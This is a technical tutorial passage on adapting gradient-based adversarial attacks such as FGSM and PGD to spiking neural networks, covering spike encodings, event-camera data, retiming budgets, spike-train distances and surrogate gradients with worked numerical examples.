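# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on spiking neural networks: adapting FGSM to spike-encoded and temporally encoded inputs

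## Spiking networks, spike encodings and the fast gradient sign method

The units of a spiking neural network (SNN) send each other spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing events written as 0 or 1 over a series of time steps, while the units of a conventional network pass on continuous numbers. Both kinds of network are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to the input that make the network misclassify it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest way to compute such a change. It was designed in 2014 for conventional networks that classify still images, where every pixel has a continuous value and every operation has a usable derivative. In a spiking network, the input values may not be continuous, and some operations may lack a usable derivative.

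### Who uses spiking networks, and why people attack them

Spiking networks appeal mainly because they can use little energy. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, explain that the hardware only has to read a stored weight when a spike arrives, without multiplying high-precision numbers, and that most units are silent most of the time. They list applications in nerve implants, drones, robots and low-power audio processing. Specialised "neuromorphic" chips run such networks. Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, describe some of these chips as entering an early commercial market and report that Intel's largest Loihi 2 system has 1.15 billion artificial neurons. The chip maker BrainChip (2026) demonstrated radar classification, human presence detection and fall detection at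 a trade fair in September.

Spiking networks are often used with event cameras, also known as dynamic vision sensors (DVS), which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. *Event-Based Vision in Space* (Capogrosso, Bonazzi and Magno, 2026) describes an event camera that recorded lightning from orbit. Researchers have also developed spiking networks that detect cloud cover from aboard small satellites. *E-CHUM* (2025) covers event cameras used on the ground to detect people and monitor cities.

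Robustness is usually tested because wrong answers matter in some of these tasks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the same case for conventional networks, citing self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection. Attacks on event camera data may also be hard to notice. The cameras' timestamps are already slightly noisy, as *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, and an attacker could shift events by a similar amount.

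It is also unsettled whether spiking networks resist attack better than conventional ones. *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) concluded that they do, although its own attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on most benchmarks. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Lun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reached a 100% success rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These high success rates don't by themselves refute the 2020 conclusion, since success also depends on how large a change the attacker may make, but they do show that spiking alone doesn't make a network safe.

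### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most of the attack literature uses the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. It adds up weighted input, loses part of the sum at each step, and fires when the sum reaches a threshold. For a single input line:

u[t] = τ · u[t−1] · (1 − s[t−1]) + w · x[t]

s[t] = 1 if u[t] ≥ V, and 0 otherwise

Here u[t] is the membrane potential, the running sum inside the neuron at step t, x[t] is the input at that step, and w is the connection weight. The leak factor τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old potential carries over to the next step. V is the threshold, and s[t] is the output, which is 1 if the neuron spikes and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − s[t−1]) resets the neuron: if it fired at the previous step, this factor is zero and removes the old potential. In a full network, each neuron sums over many inputs and adds a constant bias, but both Yu and colleagues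 and Lun and colleagues use this form of the recurrence.

Eshraghian and colleagues trace the model to Louis Lapicque, who in 1907 stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and found that it behaved roughly like a circuit of one resistor and one capacitor. Such a circuit charges under a current and drains when the current stops. The recurrence approximates that draining step by step. Eshraghian and colleagues use τ for the circuit's time constant and write the leak factor as β = e^(−1/τ), so τ can mean different things in different papers. Some networks use a soft reset, which subtracts the threshold from the potential instead of setting the potential to zero.

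As an example, we feed two different spike trains to a neuron with τ = 0.5, w = 0.7 and V = 1. A spike train is the sequence of spikes on one line. Both trains contain two spikes in five steps.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
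| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With input A, half of the first 0.70 remains when the second spike arrives, and 0.35 + 0.70 = 1.05 crosses the threshold. With input B, the second spike arrives one step later, when the leak has halved the potential twice, to 0.175, and the new spike raises it only to 0.875. The neuron therefore fires once for A and not at all for B, although both inputs contain the same number of spikes. An attacker could stop this neuron from firing on input A just by delaying the second spike by one step.

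The leak causes this. With τ set to 1, nothing drains away, and input B gives 0.70, 0.70 and 1.40, so the neuron now fires, one step later than with input A. Eshraghian and colleagues note that low-power chips such as BrainChip's Akida commonly use this leak-free version because it saves a multiplication. Input timing still matters in this version because it affects when the neuron fires.

Input A makes the neuron fire by only a narrow margin. If its two spikes had a height of 0.95 instead of 1, the potential would peak at 0.9975 and the neuron would not fire. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies neurons with potentials close to the threshold as a key factor limiting the robustness of trained spiking networks.

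A spiking classifier needs a rule for choosing a class from its output. The usual rule picks the output neuron that spikes the most, and another picks the one that spikes first. Some networks don't use spikes at the output and read a continuous value instead. An attack needs a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. With the most-spikes rule, a designer can compute a loss by treating the spike counts as class scores.

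### Turning a pixel into input over time

A photograph has no time steps, so the experimenter must choose how to present it to a spiking network over time. For example, a pixel with brightness 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 might be presented over five steps.

Direct encoding feeds the same value at every step, for example 0.8 at each of five steps. The input stays continuous, and the first layer of neurons produces the spikes. In the example neuron, the potential rises from 0.56 to 0.84, 0.98 and then 1.05 at step four, when the neuron fires. *Time to Spike?* (2025) describes direct encoding as the standard choice today.

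Rate encoding, also called Poisson or Bernoulli encoding, turns brightness into the probability of a spike. At each step the encoder draws a random number between 0 and 1 and emits a spike if the pixel's brightness is greater than that number. Draws of 0.31, 0.92, 0.55, 0.07 and 0.64 give the train 1 0 1 1 1, and a second pass over the same pixel might give 1 1 0 1 0. The average frequency matches the brightness only over many steps, and five steps can produce only six averages (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1). *Time to Spike?* also objects to the randomness, since one image can produce different predictions on different passes. An attacker's altered image may therefore fool the network on one pass but not on the next.

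Latency encoding, or time-to-first-spike encoding, gives each pixel at most one spike and encodes brightness in its timing. Under the rule in *Spiking-GAN* (2021), the spike time is one minus the brightness, multiplied by the length of the simulation. The example pixel spikes at time (1 − 0.8) × 5 = 1, so counting steps from zero, its train is 0 1 0 0 0. A darker pixel of 0.2 spikes at time 4, giving 0 0 0 0 1. Many papers use a logarithmic rule instead of this linear one. A rate code can lose one spike and still represent roughly the right brightness, but a latency code has only one spike per pixel. Delaying that spike by one step changes a pixel of 0.8 to 0.6.

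An event camera needs no encoder, because its output already consists of events. Each pixel stores the logarithm of the brightness at its last event and compares the current value with it. When the difference reaches a contrast threshold, the pixel emits an event consisting of two coordinates, a timestamp (typically precise to a microsecond) and a polarity, which is ON for brighter and OFF for darker. *Focus Is All You Need* (2019) gives a change of 10 to 15% as a typical threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 in log brightness, about 10%, and the light on one pixel rises from 100 units to 125. The logarithm grows by 0.22, enough for two ON events. If the light then falls to 110, the logarithm drops 0.105 below the level stored at the second event, and the pixel emits one OFF event. If the brightness at a pixel doesn't change, the pixel emits nothing apart from noise.

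Networks that run in discrete steps cannot take raw timestamps, so engineers group the events into time bins to form an event grid, with one channel for each polarity. If the bins are one millisecond wide, and two ON events occur at 1.2 and 1.7 milliseconds and an OFF event at 3.4, an integer grid stores the number of events per bin, so its ON channel is 0 2 0 0 0. A binary grid stores only whether any event occurred, so its ON channel is 0 1 0 0 0. The OFF channel is 0 0 0 1 0 in both. Binning discards the exact times, and a binary grid also discards the counts. Lun and colleagues report that most neuromorphic processors accept only binary input, with Loihi 2 and the Chinese chip Tianjic among the exceptions. An attack that needs fractional or multi-valued inputs would therefore not run on much of the hardware it targets.

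### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM as a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the original input, x′ the attacked input, f the network, f(x) its output, y the correct label and L the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓ L, has one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of each number, as +1, −1 or 0. The step size ε is the most that any pixel can change. For three pixels with gradients 0.03, −2.1 and 0, and ε = 0.1, FGSM brightens the first by 0.1, darkens the second by 0.1 and leaves the third alone. Implementations usually clip the result to the range 0 to 1. To push the network towards a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces y with that label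 and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Goodfellow and colleagues justify keeping only the signs of the gradients, and discarding their sizes, with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If no input may change by more than ε, the sum rises most when every input moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the sum grows by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. On a 28-by-28 image with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the sum grows by 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84.

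Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for the same step to cause misclassifications. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a step of 0.25 produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network. Those models were early and undefended, and the figures are now of historical interest. The argument has held up better. It assumes that the loss keeps changing in the direction of the gradient for at least a distance of ε.

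FGSM buys its speed with that assumption. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its designers aimed for a fast attack and not for an optimal one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) spends more computation and checks the direction again along the way:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵏ⁾), y)) )

The index k counts iterations, and α is the step size, normally smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. The attack often starts from a random point inside the allowed range so that repeated runs cover different regions. The limit ε on how far an attack may change the input is one kind of perturbation budget.

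To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five test images per dataset. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. Many robustness claims depend on this conjecture, but it came from work on conventional networks, whose computed gradient is the true slope of the loss, unlike that of a spiking network.

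### Why FGSM does not work as it stands

Liang and colleagues set out three obstacles in 2020, and the example neuron runs into all of them.

**The firing step has no useful derivative.** A neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. If the example neuron receives a directly encoded pixel of 0.70, its potential rises towards 0.98 and never reaches the threshold. With a pixel of 0.71, the potential rises towards 0.994 and the neuron still doesn't fire. Because the output doesn't change, the gradient is zero, the sign of zero is zero, and FGSM leaves the pixel as it was. It therefore misses a successful attack only 0.1 away, since a pixel of 0.80 would make the neuron fire. Attackers get round this by computing the gradient with a surrogate gradient, a smooth function that stands in for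 the missing derivative. This is an approximation, and Liang and colleagues found that the input gradient could sometimes still be zero everywhere.

**A continuous step can turn a binary spike train into an invalid input.** Suppose the attacker wants the silent neuron to fire on input B, 1 0 1 0 0. Its potential comes closest to the threshold at step three, and the potential there rises with each of the first three inputs, so a signed step with ε = 0.2 gives 1.2 0.2 1.2 0 0. The potential reaches 1.12 and the neuron fires, but the input is no longer a spike train, and hardware that accepts only binary input can't receive it. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 leaves 1 0.2 1 0 0, for which the potential peaks at 0.945 and the neuron stays silent. Rounding to whole spikes then restores the original input, 1 0 1 0 0, as it does for every ε below 0.5. Adding a whole spike at step two, or moving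 either existing spike there, would make the neuron fire, because two spikes in neighbouring steps lift the potential to 1.05. Image methods are easier to adapt to integer grids, and Yu and colleagues observe that attacks on these grids largely reuse them.

The gradient for an image has one value per pixel and colour channel, while the gradient for a spiking input also has separate values for each time step. A sensor of 128 by 128 pixels with two polarities and ten time bins therefore yields 327,680 values. Input B, which has a single line, yields five. The slopes of the potential at step three with respect to those five inputs are 0.175, 0.35, 0.7, 0 and 0, because earlier input has partly leaked away by then and later input arrives too late to affect it. To get these values, the attacker has to trace the calculation backwards through time as well as through the layers. Liang and colleagues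 point out that older methods of training spiking networks did not provide such gradients. Some adjusted each connection from local activity and never computed an input gradient, and others converted a trained conventional network, whose gradients have no time axis.

How an attacker uses the five slopes depends on the encoding. Under direct encoding, the five inputs are copies of one pixel and must all change together, so the attacker adds the slopes and takes the sign of the total. Under rate encoding, the spikes are drawn at random based on the pixel value. With a latency code, or when the attacker may only move spikes, the relevant quantity is how the loss would change if a spike came slightly earlier. None of the five slopes gives this directly, because each describes a change of value at one fixed time step. Moving a spike means removing it at one step and adding it at another, and FGSM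 treats those as two unrelated changes.

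## Choosing what the attacker may change and how much

Every attack has a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, wants and may change. Gradient-based attacks on spiking networks usually assume a white-box attacker, who has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. They usually aim for any wrong answer rather than a particular one. Both assumptions come unchanged from work on conventional networks. Deciding what the attacker may change is more complicated with spikes, because the attacker could alter the brightness of pixels before encoding, add or remove a spike in a time bin, or move an existing spike to a different time.

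### Pixel values, spikes and spike times

Changing pixel values suits a network that classifies photographs. The attacker needs access only to the image, not the spikes inside the system. The results are easy to compare with those for conventional networks because both use the same budget, the largest change ε allowed to any pixel. A common value is 8/255, or eight brightness levels of an 8-bit image. The pixel of 0.8 from the encoding examples is level 204, so the attacker can move it to any level from 196 to 212, or from 0.769 to 0.831.

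This budget limits the change to the image but is a poor guide to how much the spikes change. If the attacker brightens the pixel from 0.8 to 0.831, a rate encoder produces a different spike only when its random draw falls between those two values. The chance of this is 3.1% at each step and about 15% over five steps. Under the linear latency rule, the spike time moves from 1 to 0.84, which rounds back to 1, so the attack has to rely on other pixels.

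The attacker can add and delete events, since an event camera records no pixel values to alter. On a binary grid, this means flipping bins between 0 and 1. A limit on the largest change doesn't work there, because any ε below 1 rules out every flip and ε = 1 lets the attacker rewrite the whole recording. The natural budget is the number of flipped bins, often written L⁰. Integer grids can still use a limit on the largest change.

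Flipping is the most general choice, because some set of flips can turn any binary input into any other, but a real attacker may not be able to do it. Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, point out that adding and suppressing single events requires control over the camera's output stream. They consider it more realistic for an attacker to place a light-emitting device in the camera's view, which they simulated with patches of extra events. Such a device can add events but is poorly suited to removing them. This limitation may matter little, since their flipping attack on handwritten digits added 28 events for every one it removed.

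Spike retiming moves existing spikes in time. Yu and colleagues require each spike to stay within the recording and on its own line, meaning the same pixel and polarity, and they allow at most one spike per time bin on each line. The attack therefore leaves the number of spikes on every line unchanged, so a monitor that checks only event counts or firing rates would not detect it. It also targets the timing information that spiking networks are supposed to exploit.

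### Three budgets for retiming

Yu and colleagues define three budgets. B∞ limits how far any single spike can shift, B₁ limits the total shift across all spikes, and B₀ limits the number of spikes moved. The table applies them to input A from the neuron example, 1 1 0 0 0.

| New spike train | What moved | Largest shift | Total shift | Spikes moved | Bins changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 0 0 | second spike, by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
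| 1 0 0 0 1 | second spike, by 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 0 1 1 0 | both spikes, by 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 1 1 0 0 | both spikes, by 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A moved spike changes at most two bins, the one it leaves and the one it enters. It can change fewer, as in the last row, where the first spike enters step two just as the second leaves it, so that bin still holds a 1. Moving only the first spike, by two steps, would produce the same train. Because spikes carry no labels, the same change can count as two spikes moved with a largest shift of one step, or as one spike moved with a largest shift of two, and these budgets can measure it differently depending on which description is used.

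Moving one spike can change two bins, which matters when comparing retiming with flipping. Yu and colleagues match the number of moved spikes in their attack to the number of changed bins in two flipping attacks, so at a budget of 4,000, retiming may change up to 8,000 bins and flipping only 4,000. However, the flipping attacks may put a spike anywhere, while retiming can only move a spike within its own line.

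The three budgets are also hard to compare in size. Yu and colleagues report that 4,000 moves affect 2.45% of the spikes on DVS-Gesture, a dataset of hand and arm gestures, which implies about 163,000 spikes per recording. A largest-shift budget of one bin lets the attacker move all 163,000 spikes, wherever there is room. A budget of 4,000 moves leaves at least 97% of the spikes in place but lets each moved spike travel up to nine bins in a ten-bin recording. Yu and colleagues also tried an attack that must satisfy all three limits at once, which rules out both extremes.

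On integer grids, Yu and colleagues enforce the budget with a projection step that moves all the events in a bin together and counts this as one move. The number of "spikes moved" can therefore be lower than the number of events whose timing changes.

### Equal counts do not guarantee an equal meaning

A misclassification counts against a network only if the attack hasn't changed the correct answer. A person can check this for a photograph by looking at the altered image. Few people can read a spike train, so researchers rely on substitute checks, such as requiring the attack to preserve the number of spikes on every input line.

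In *Beyond Rate Coding* (2025), Yu, Sun and Goodman, a different group from the retiming attack's designers, tested how much information remains when spike counts carry none. Using spoken digits converted to spikes, they discarded input lines that were too often silent, then randomly deleted spikes until each remaining line had the same number of spikes in every recording. A network that used only counts could then do no better than chance (5%). A spiking network reached 23.3% accuracy, and one that could also learn transmission delays reached 47.9%.

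The spoken word therefore affects the timing even when all counts are equal. In this dataset, an attacker with no limit on shifts could turn any recording into any other without changing a single count. If the result were a recording of a different word, the network should classify it differently. Limiting how many spikes move and how far protects the meaning, and preserving the counts adds little to that protection.

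Playing a recording backwards is a simpler change that keeps every count, but people find reversed speech unintelligible, as Yu, Sun and Goodman note. Reversing the original digits, which still had informative counts, made their spiking networks less accurate than the count-only network. Reversal could also be a problem on DVS-Gesture, which includes clockwise and counterclockwise versions of the same arm movement. Büchel and colleagues say that a model needs temporal features to tell them apart. Reversing a clockwise recording would make the arm turn counterclockwise, although the ON and OFF events would be swapped compared with a real counterclockwise gesture.

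The pattern of the shifts matters as well as their size. Yu, Sun and Goodman added random shifts with a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds in two ways. Accuracy stayed more than 10% above that of the count-only network when each spike was shifted independently, but fell to the count-only level when all spikes on a line received the same shift. A shared shift keeps the intervals within each line but destroys the alignment between lines. The average shift per spike is about the same in both cases, so a budget on total shift would hardly distinguish them.

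### Measuring the distance between spike trains

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem when they wanted to know whether a neuron had responded in the same way twice. Victor and Purpura proposed a distance in 1996 that is the lowest total cost of turning one spike train into another. Inserting or deleting a spike costs 1, and shifting a spike by Δt costs q·|Δt|, where q sets how much timing matters. For a single displaced spike, the cost is

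cost = min(q·|Δt|, 2)

because deleting the spike and inserting a new one at the right time always costs 2. Shifting is cheaper as long as q·|Δt| is below 2, so any move longer than 2/q counts as a deletion plus an insertion. *Distinct neuronal types contribute to hybrid temporal encoding strategies*, a study of the auditory cortex, uses the same rule.

With q = 0.5 per step, the limit is four steps. Delaying the second spike of input A by one step adds 0.5 to the distance, and moving a spike by six steps adds 2 instead of 3. With q = 3, the limit is two thirds of a step, so even the one-step delay adds 2. With q = 0, shifts add nothing, and the distance is just the difference in spike counts.

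The distance connects two of the budgets already described. *SpikeShip*, which presents a method for finding patterns in neural recordings, notes that when two trains have equal spike counts and q is small enough, only shifts contribute to the distance. The distance is then q times the smallest total shift that turns one train into the other, so it behaves like B₁. When q exceeds 2 per step, shifting a spike always adds more to the distance than deleting it and inserting another, so on a binary grid the distance is the number of flipped bins. For values of q between these extremes, a short move adds less than two flips and a long move adds the same as two flips. None of the three retiming budgets reproduces this behavior by itself.

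van Rossum (2001), in *A Novel Spike Distance*, offers a smoother alternative. It replaces each spike with a tail that jumps to 1 and decays exponentially with time constant t_c. If f and g are the two trains after this step, then

D² = (1/t_c) ∫ (f(t) − g(t))² dt

Inserting or deleting one spike gives D² = 1/2. Shifting one spike by δt gives 1 − e^(−|δt|/t_c), which rises from zero toward 1 as the shift grows. A large shift therefore again counts as a deletion plus an insertion, but there is no sharp cutoff. When t_c is very short, D² is half the number of spikes that don't coincide, and when t_c is very long, it is half the squared difference in spike counts.

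If the tails decay at the same rate as the example neuron's potential, which halves at every step, the formula gives D² = 1/2 for a one-step shift, the same as for inserting a new spike. This fits the earlier example, in which a one-step delay was enough to silence the neuron. Van Rossum recommends a t_c somewhat longer than the membrane's time constant, which would make D² slightly smaller for the shift.

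Neither distance determines whether the meaning has changed, since both depend on a chosen parameter. The auditory study describes varying q to find the value that best separates the responses to different stimuli. An attacker could do the same with clean recordings and keep all shifts well below 2/q. This limit would be easier to defend than the round numbers of bins and moves that Yu and colleagues use, though it would still describe the recordings as a whole and not guarantee the label of any single recording.

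### Does retiming look like sensor jitter?

Whether retiming could be mistaken for sensor noise depends on how long a time bin lasts. Yu and colleagues divide each recording into ten bins (T = 10), and the smallest possible timing shift is one bin.

N-MNIST consists of handwritten digits that a moving event camera recorded from a screen. Orchard, Jayawant and colleagues (2015) moved the camera three times per digit, at intervals of 100 milliseconds, for a total of 300 milliseconds (*Converting Static Image Datasets to Spiking Neuromorphic Datasets Using Saccades*). For CIFAR10-DVS, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) moved 10,000 small photographs in repeated loops in front of the camera (*CIFAR10-DVS*). These recordings last 1.298 seconds on average, according to *Efficient Processing of Spatio-Temporal Data Streams With Spiking Neural Networks*.

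Yu and colleagues do not give a duration for DVS-Gesture. Büchel and colleagues cut its recordings into 200-millisecond slices, and even a slice that short would have 20-millisecond bins.

| Dataset | Length | Width of one bin at T = 10 | Width in microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 300 ms | 30 ms | 30,000 |
| DVS-Gesture, one slice | 200 ms | 20 ms | 20,000 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 1,298 ms | about 130 ms | about 130,000 |

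Event cameras record time in microseconds. Real jitter can be much larger than a microsecond, especially in dim light, but a bin is still far longer than the jitter. On N-MNIST, a bin lasts more than 20 milliseconds. On CIFAR10-DVS, *Extreme Early Image Recognition Using Event-Based Vision* counts 24 image movements of 54 milliseconds each, so one bin covers more than two of them. Moving an event by a full bin width there puts it in a part of the recording where the image was moving in a different direction.

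A small shift can carry an event into the next bin if the event lies close to the edge. Van Rossum criticised binning because a spike that has only just left its bin looks the same as one that has moved much further, while a spike that moves within its bin seems not to have moved. If jitter delayed every event by a full millisecond and events were spread evenly over each bin, only those in the last millisecond of a bin would cross into the next, which is 3.3% of events on N-MNIST and 0.8% on CIFAR10-DVS. A largest-shift budget of one bin lets the attacker move every event into a different bin.

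Real jitter would also change the counts on a binary grid. If jitter delays the first event of 1 1 0 0 0 into the second bin, the two events merge and the line becomes 0 1 0 0 0. If two events share a bin and one moves into an empty neighbour, the count rises from one to two. The retiming attack allows neither change. It also tends to delay ON events and advance OFF events, a pattern that purely random jitter would not produce.

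The comparison with jitter is therefore not convincing at T = 10. An attacker could make it convincing by using the raw timestamps to move only events close to a bin edge, but the grid no longer contains those timestamps. Narrower bins would also help. Büchel and colleagues used bins of 5 ms for N-MNIST, 2 ms for gestures on a neuromorphic chip and 0.5 ms for their patches. For CIFAR10-DVS, *Efficient Processing of Spatio-Temporal Data Streams With Spiking Neural Networks* used 48 frames of 27 ms, while *SE-SNN* used 16 frames per recording. A shift of one bin can thus mean anything from 0.5 to 130 ms, so a retiming budget is hard to judge unless its author also states it in milliseconds.

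### Would a person still see the same gesture?

The most direct test would be to show people videos of the clean and attacked recordings and ask them to name the gesture. Yu and colleagues state that their work involved no human subjects, and Büchel and colleagues report no such test. Both groups rely instead on pictures of attacked recordings.

Yu and colleagues observe in their pictures that the strokes of hands and arms stay largely intact and that many of the moved events belong to the background. With a budget of 4,000 moves, a person could plausibly still recognise the gesture, because more than 97% of the events keep their place and order. This is less plausible for their largest per-spike budget of three bins, which lets every event move by up to 30% of the recording in either direction. Such moves could blur or even alter the order that distinguishes clockwise from counterclockwise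 movement. A high success rate at that budget may be partly due to recordings that no longer have a clear correct answer.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of inputs the network first classified correctly that the attack makes it misclassify. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network classifies correctly under attack. If C inputs are correct before the attack, and R of those are still correct afterwards, then

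success rate = (C − R) / C = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

This assumes that inputs the network already got wrong still count as wrong under attack, even if the attack happens to correct one.

One network that Yu and colleagues trained to resist retiming has a clean accuracy of 68.75% and a robust accuracy of 54.51%, or 198 and 157 correct answers on the 288 test recordings. The attack therefore made 41 of the 198 correct answers wrong, a success rate of 20.7%. Yu and colleagues report the same rate, but they also state that the success rate equals 100% minus robust accuracy, which would give 45.5% here. That formula holds only if robust accuracy is measured as a share of the initially correct inputs.

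A poor network can also have a low attack success rate. Yu and colleagues trained another network against all three budgets together, and its clean accuracy fell to 15.97%, or 46 correct recordings. The same attack succeeded on 26.1% of those, only slightly more than the first network's 20.7%, but robust accuracy was just 11.8%, compared with 54.5% for the first network. Judging a defence therefore requires the clean accuracy as well as the success rate.

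Both success rates should be reported with the size of the change. Yu and colleagues fix a budget and report how often the attack succeeds within it. Büchel and colleagues let their attack search for a small change without a fixed limit, which almost guarantees a success rate close to 100%, so the median number of changed bins is more informative. They compute that median only over successful attacks, so failing on difficult inputs could lower it.

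Small samples make measured success rates less certain. Yu and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified recordings from CIFAR10-DVS, so a measured success rate of 80% has a standard error of about four percentage points. Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, have lower success rates that are not comparable with those of untargeted attacks.

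## Computing an input gradient through neurons that fire or stay silent

An attacker who can change pixels, spikes or spike times must find which changes raise the loss. Backpropagation through time traces effects that appear several time steps after the input, and a surrogate gradient replaces the missing derivative of the firing step. Several research groups have designed surrogates for attacks because the attacker may not know which surrogate was used in training, and the training surrogate is often not the best one for an attack.

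### Backpropagation through time

Backpropagation starts at the loss and works backwards through the layers, multiplying local derivatives. Backpropagation through time does the same for a network with memory. It treats a run of five time steps as five linked copies of the network with the same weights, and works backwards through both the copies and the layers. Papers on spiking networks often call this spatio-temporal backpropagation (STBP), and an "STBP attack" usually means one that reuses the surrogate from training.

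A neuron's potential at step t can affect the loss along three paths. If the neuron fires, its spike reaches the next layer. If it doesn't fire, the leak carries part of the potential over to step t+1. Firing also resets the neuron, which lowers its potential at step t+1. Liang and colleagues include all three paths, which for the neuron model used here gives

∂L/∂s[t] = Σₖ wₖ · ∂L/∂uₖ[t] − τ · u[t] · ∂L/∂u[t+1]

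∂L/∂u[t] = g(u[t] − V) · ∂L/∂s[t] + τ · (1 − s[t]) · ∂L/∂u[t+1]

The sum over the neurons k of the next layer is the path through the layers, the term with −τ · u[t] is the reset path, and the term with τ · (1 − s[t]) is the leak path. For an output neuron, the direct derivative of the loss with respect to its spikes replaces the sum. The attacker starts at the last time step, where the terms for t+1 are zero, and works back to the first. The input gradient ∂L/∂x[t] is then the sum of w · ∂L/∂u[t] over all the neurons that receive the input.

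The surrogate function g replaces the derivative of the firing step in the backward pass. The forward pass is unchanged, so the neurons still emit only zeros and ones. This function multiplies every gradient that arrives through the layers or the reset. It does not multiply gradients along the leak path, but that path only links a neuron's potential to its own later potential. A gradient must therefore pass through g at least once in every layer to get from the loss back to the input.

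### A surrogate gradient for the example neuron

The simplest surrogate is a rectangle centred on the threshold, equal to 1/a if the potential lies within a/2 of the threshold and 0 otherwise. With a = 0.5, the example neuron (τ = 0.5, w = 0.7, V = 1) passes a gradient only when its potential is between 0.75 and 1.25, where the surrogate equals 2. The table shows the gradient of the neuron's total spike count with respect to each input.

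| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential on input A (1 1 0 0 0) | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surrogate, a = 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, a = 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential on input B (1 0 1 0 0) | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Surrogate, a = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, a = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, a = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

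On input A, only the potential at step two lies in the window. The second input acts on that potential directly, so the gradient for that input is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The first input affects it through the leak, which halves the gradient to 0.7. Later inputs arrive after the spike, when the potential is back at zero and far from the threshold.

On input B, the neuron stays silent, but its potential of 0.875 at step three is close enough to the threshold to pass a gradient. The gradient's three entries are the slopes of that potential (0.175, 0.35 and 0.7) multiplied by 2. If the attacker narrows the window to a = 0.2, it runs only from 0.9 to 1.1, so 0.875 falls outside it and the whole gradient is zero.

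Even the useful version of this gradient is only a rough guide. For input B, it is correctly positive at step two, where an extra spike would make the neuron fire. It is zero at step four, although a whole extra spike there would also make the neuron fire by raising the potential from 0.44 to 1.14. The window excludes step four because the potential before the extra spike is too far from the threshold.

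The reset path does not affect these results, but it can matter. On the input 1 1 1 0 0, the neuron fires at step two. Reducing the second input from 1 to 0.9 lowers the potential at that step to 0.98, so the neuron neither fires nor resets. Half of that potential remains when the third spike arrives and raises it to 1.19, so the neuron fires one step later and the spike count stays the same. With a rectangle of width 1, the gradient for the second input is 0.70 if the attacker ignores the reset and 0.33 if the attacker includes it. The smaller value is closer to the true effect on the spike count, which is zero for this small change.

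### Gradients that vanish and gradients that mislead

A real network has many neurons, so one silent neuron outside the window does little harm. But a path from the loss to the input carries a gradient only if it passes through a neuron near its threshold in every layer. If one neuron in ten were near its threshold at a given moment, independently of the others, a path through five layers would carry a gradient at that moment with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Large networks have many paths, but sometimes none of them carries a gradient.

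Liang and colleagues counted how often this happened at the first step of an untargeted attack, using a rectangular surrogate. They tested 500 inputs from each dataset on networks trained with either a squared-error or a cross-entropy loss. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Inputs with an all-zero gradient, out of 500 | MNIST | N-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR10-DVS |
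|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error loss | 436 | 130 | 103 | 41 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 471 | 256 | 105 | 32 |

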